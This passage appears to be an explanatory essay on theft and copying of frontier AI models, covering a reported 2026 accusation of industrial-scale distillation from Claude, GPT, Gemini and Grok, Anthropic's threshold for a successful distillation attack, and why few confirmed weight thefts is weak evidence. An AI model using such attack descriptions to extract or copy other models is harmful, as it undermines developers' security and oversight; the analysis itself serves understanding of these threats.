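- In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). They did this by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. No weights have to leave the developer.

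Distillation also involves far less data than a weight file contains. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and measurably improves the copying model. If each transcript held 10,000 tokens, 10,000 transcripts would total about 400 MB, a tiny fraction of the size of K3's file.

The lack of confirmed thefts is good evidence that nobody has published a closed frontier model. Thousands of people would try the model, and some would identify it from its answers, as happened with Mistral's model within days. The lack of confirmed thefts is much weaker evidence that nobody has stolen one. A spy agency or a rival company would keep its copy secret, and an extortion group that received a ransom might do the same, at least for a while. The developer might also not know about the theft.

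A developer that knew its weights had been stolen might not have to tell the public. Breach laws mostly cover personal data, which weight files are not meant to contain. California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report stolen weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 intrusion that April, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from The New York Times. OpenAI had decided not to announce it because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

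The record also doesn't show how many criminals have tried to steal frontier weights. The defences are probably good if extortion groups have made many serious attempts and all have failed, but the clean record is weak evidence about the defences if these groups have hardly tried because ordinary companies are easier to rob and quicker to pay.

A developer's own account of its incidents is better evidence than no account. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and at least 200 employees must receive the full text, so hiding a known theft would require many people to stay quiet. This is a reason to give some trust to Anthropic's statement that no weights got out in the April 2026 incident, although the statement covers only one incident at one company.
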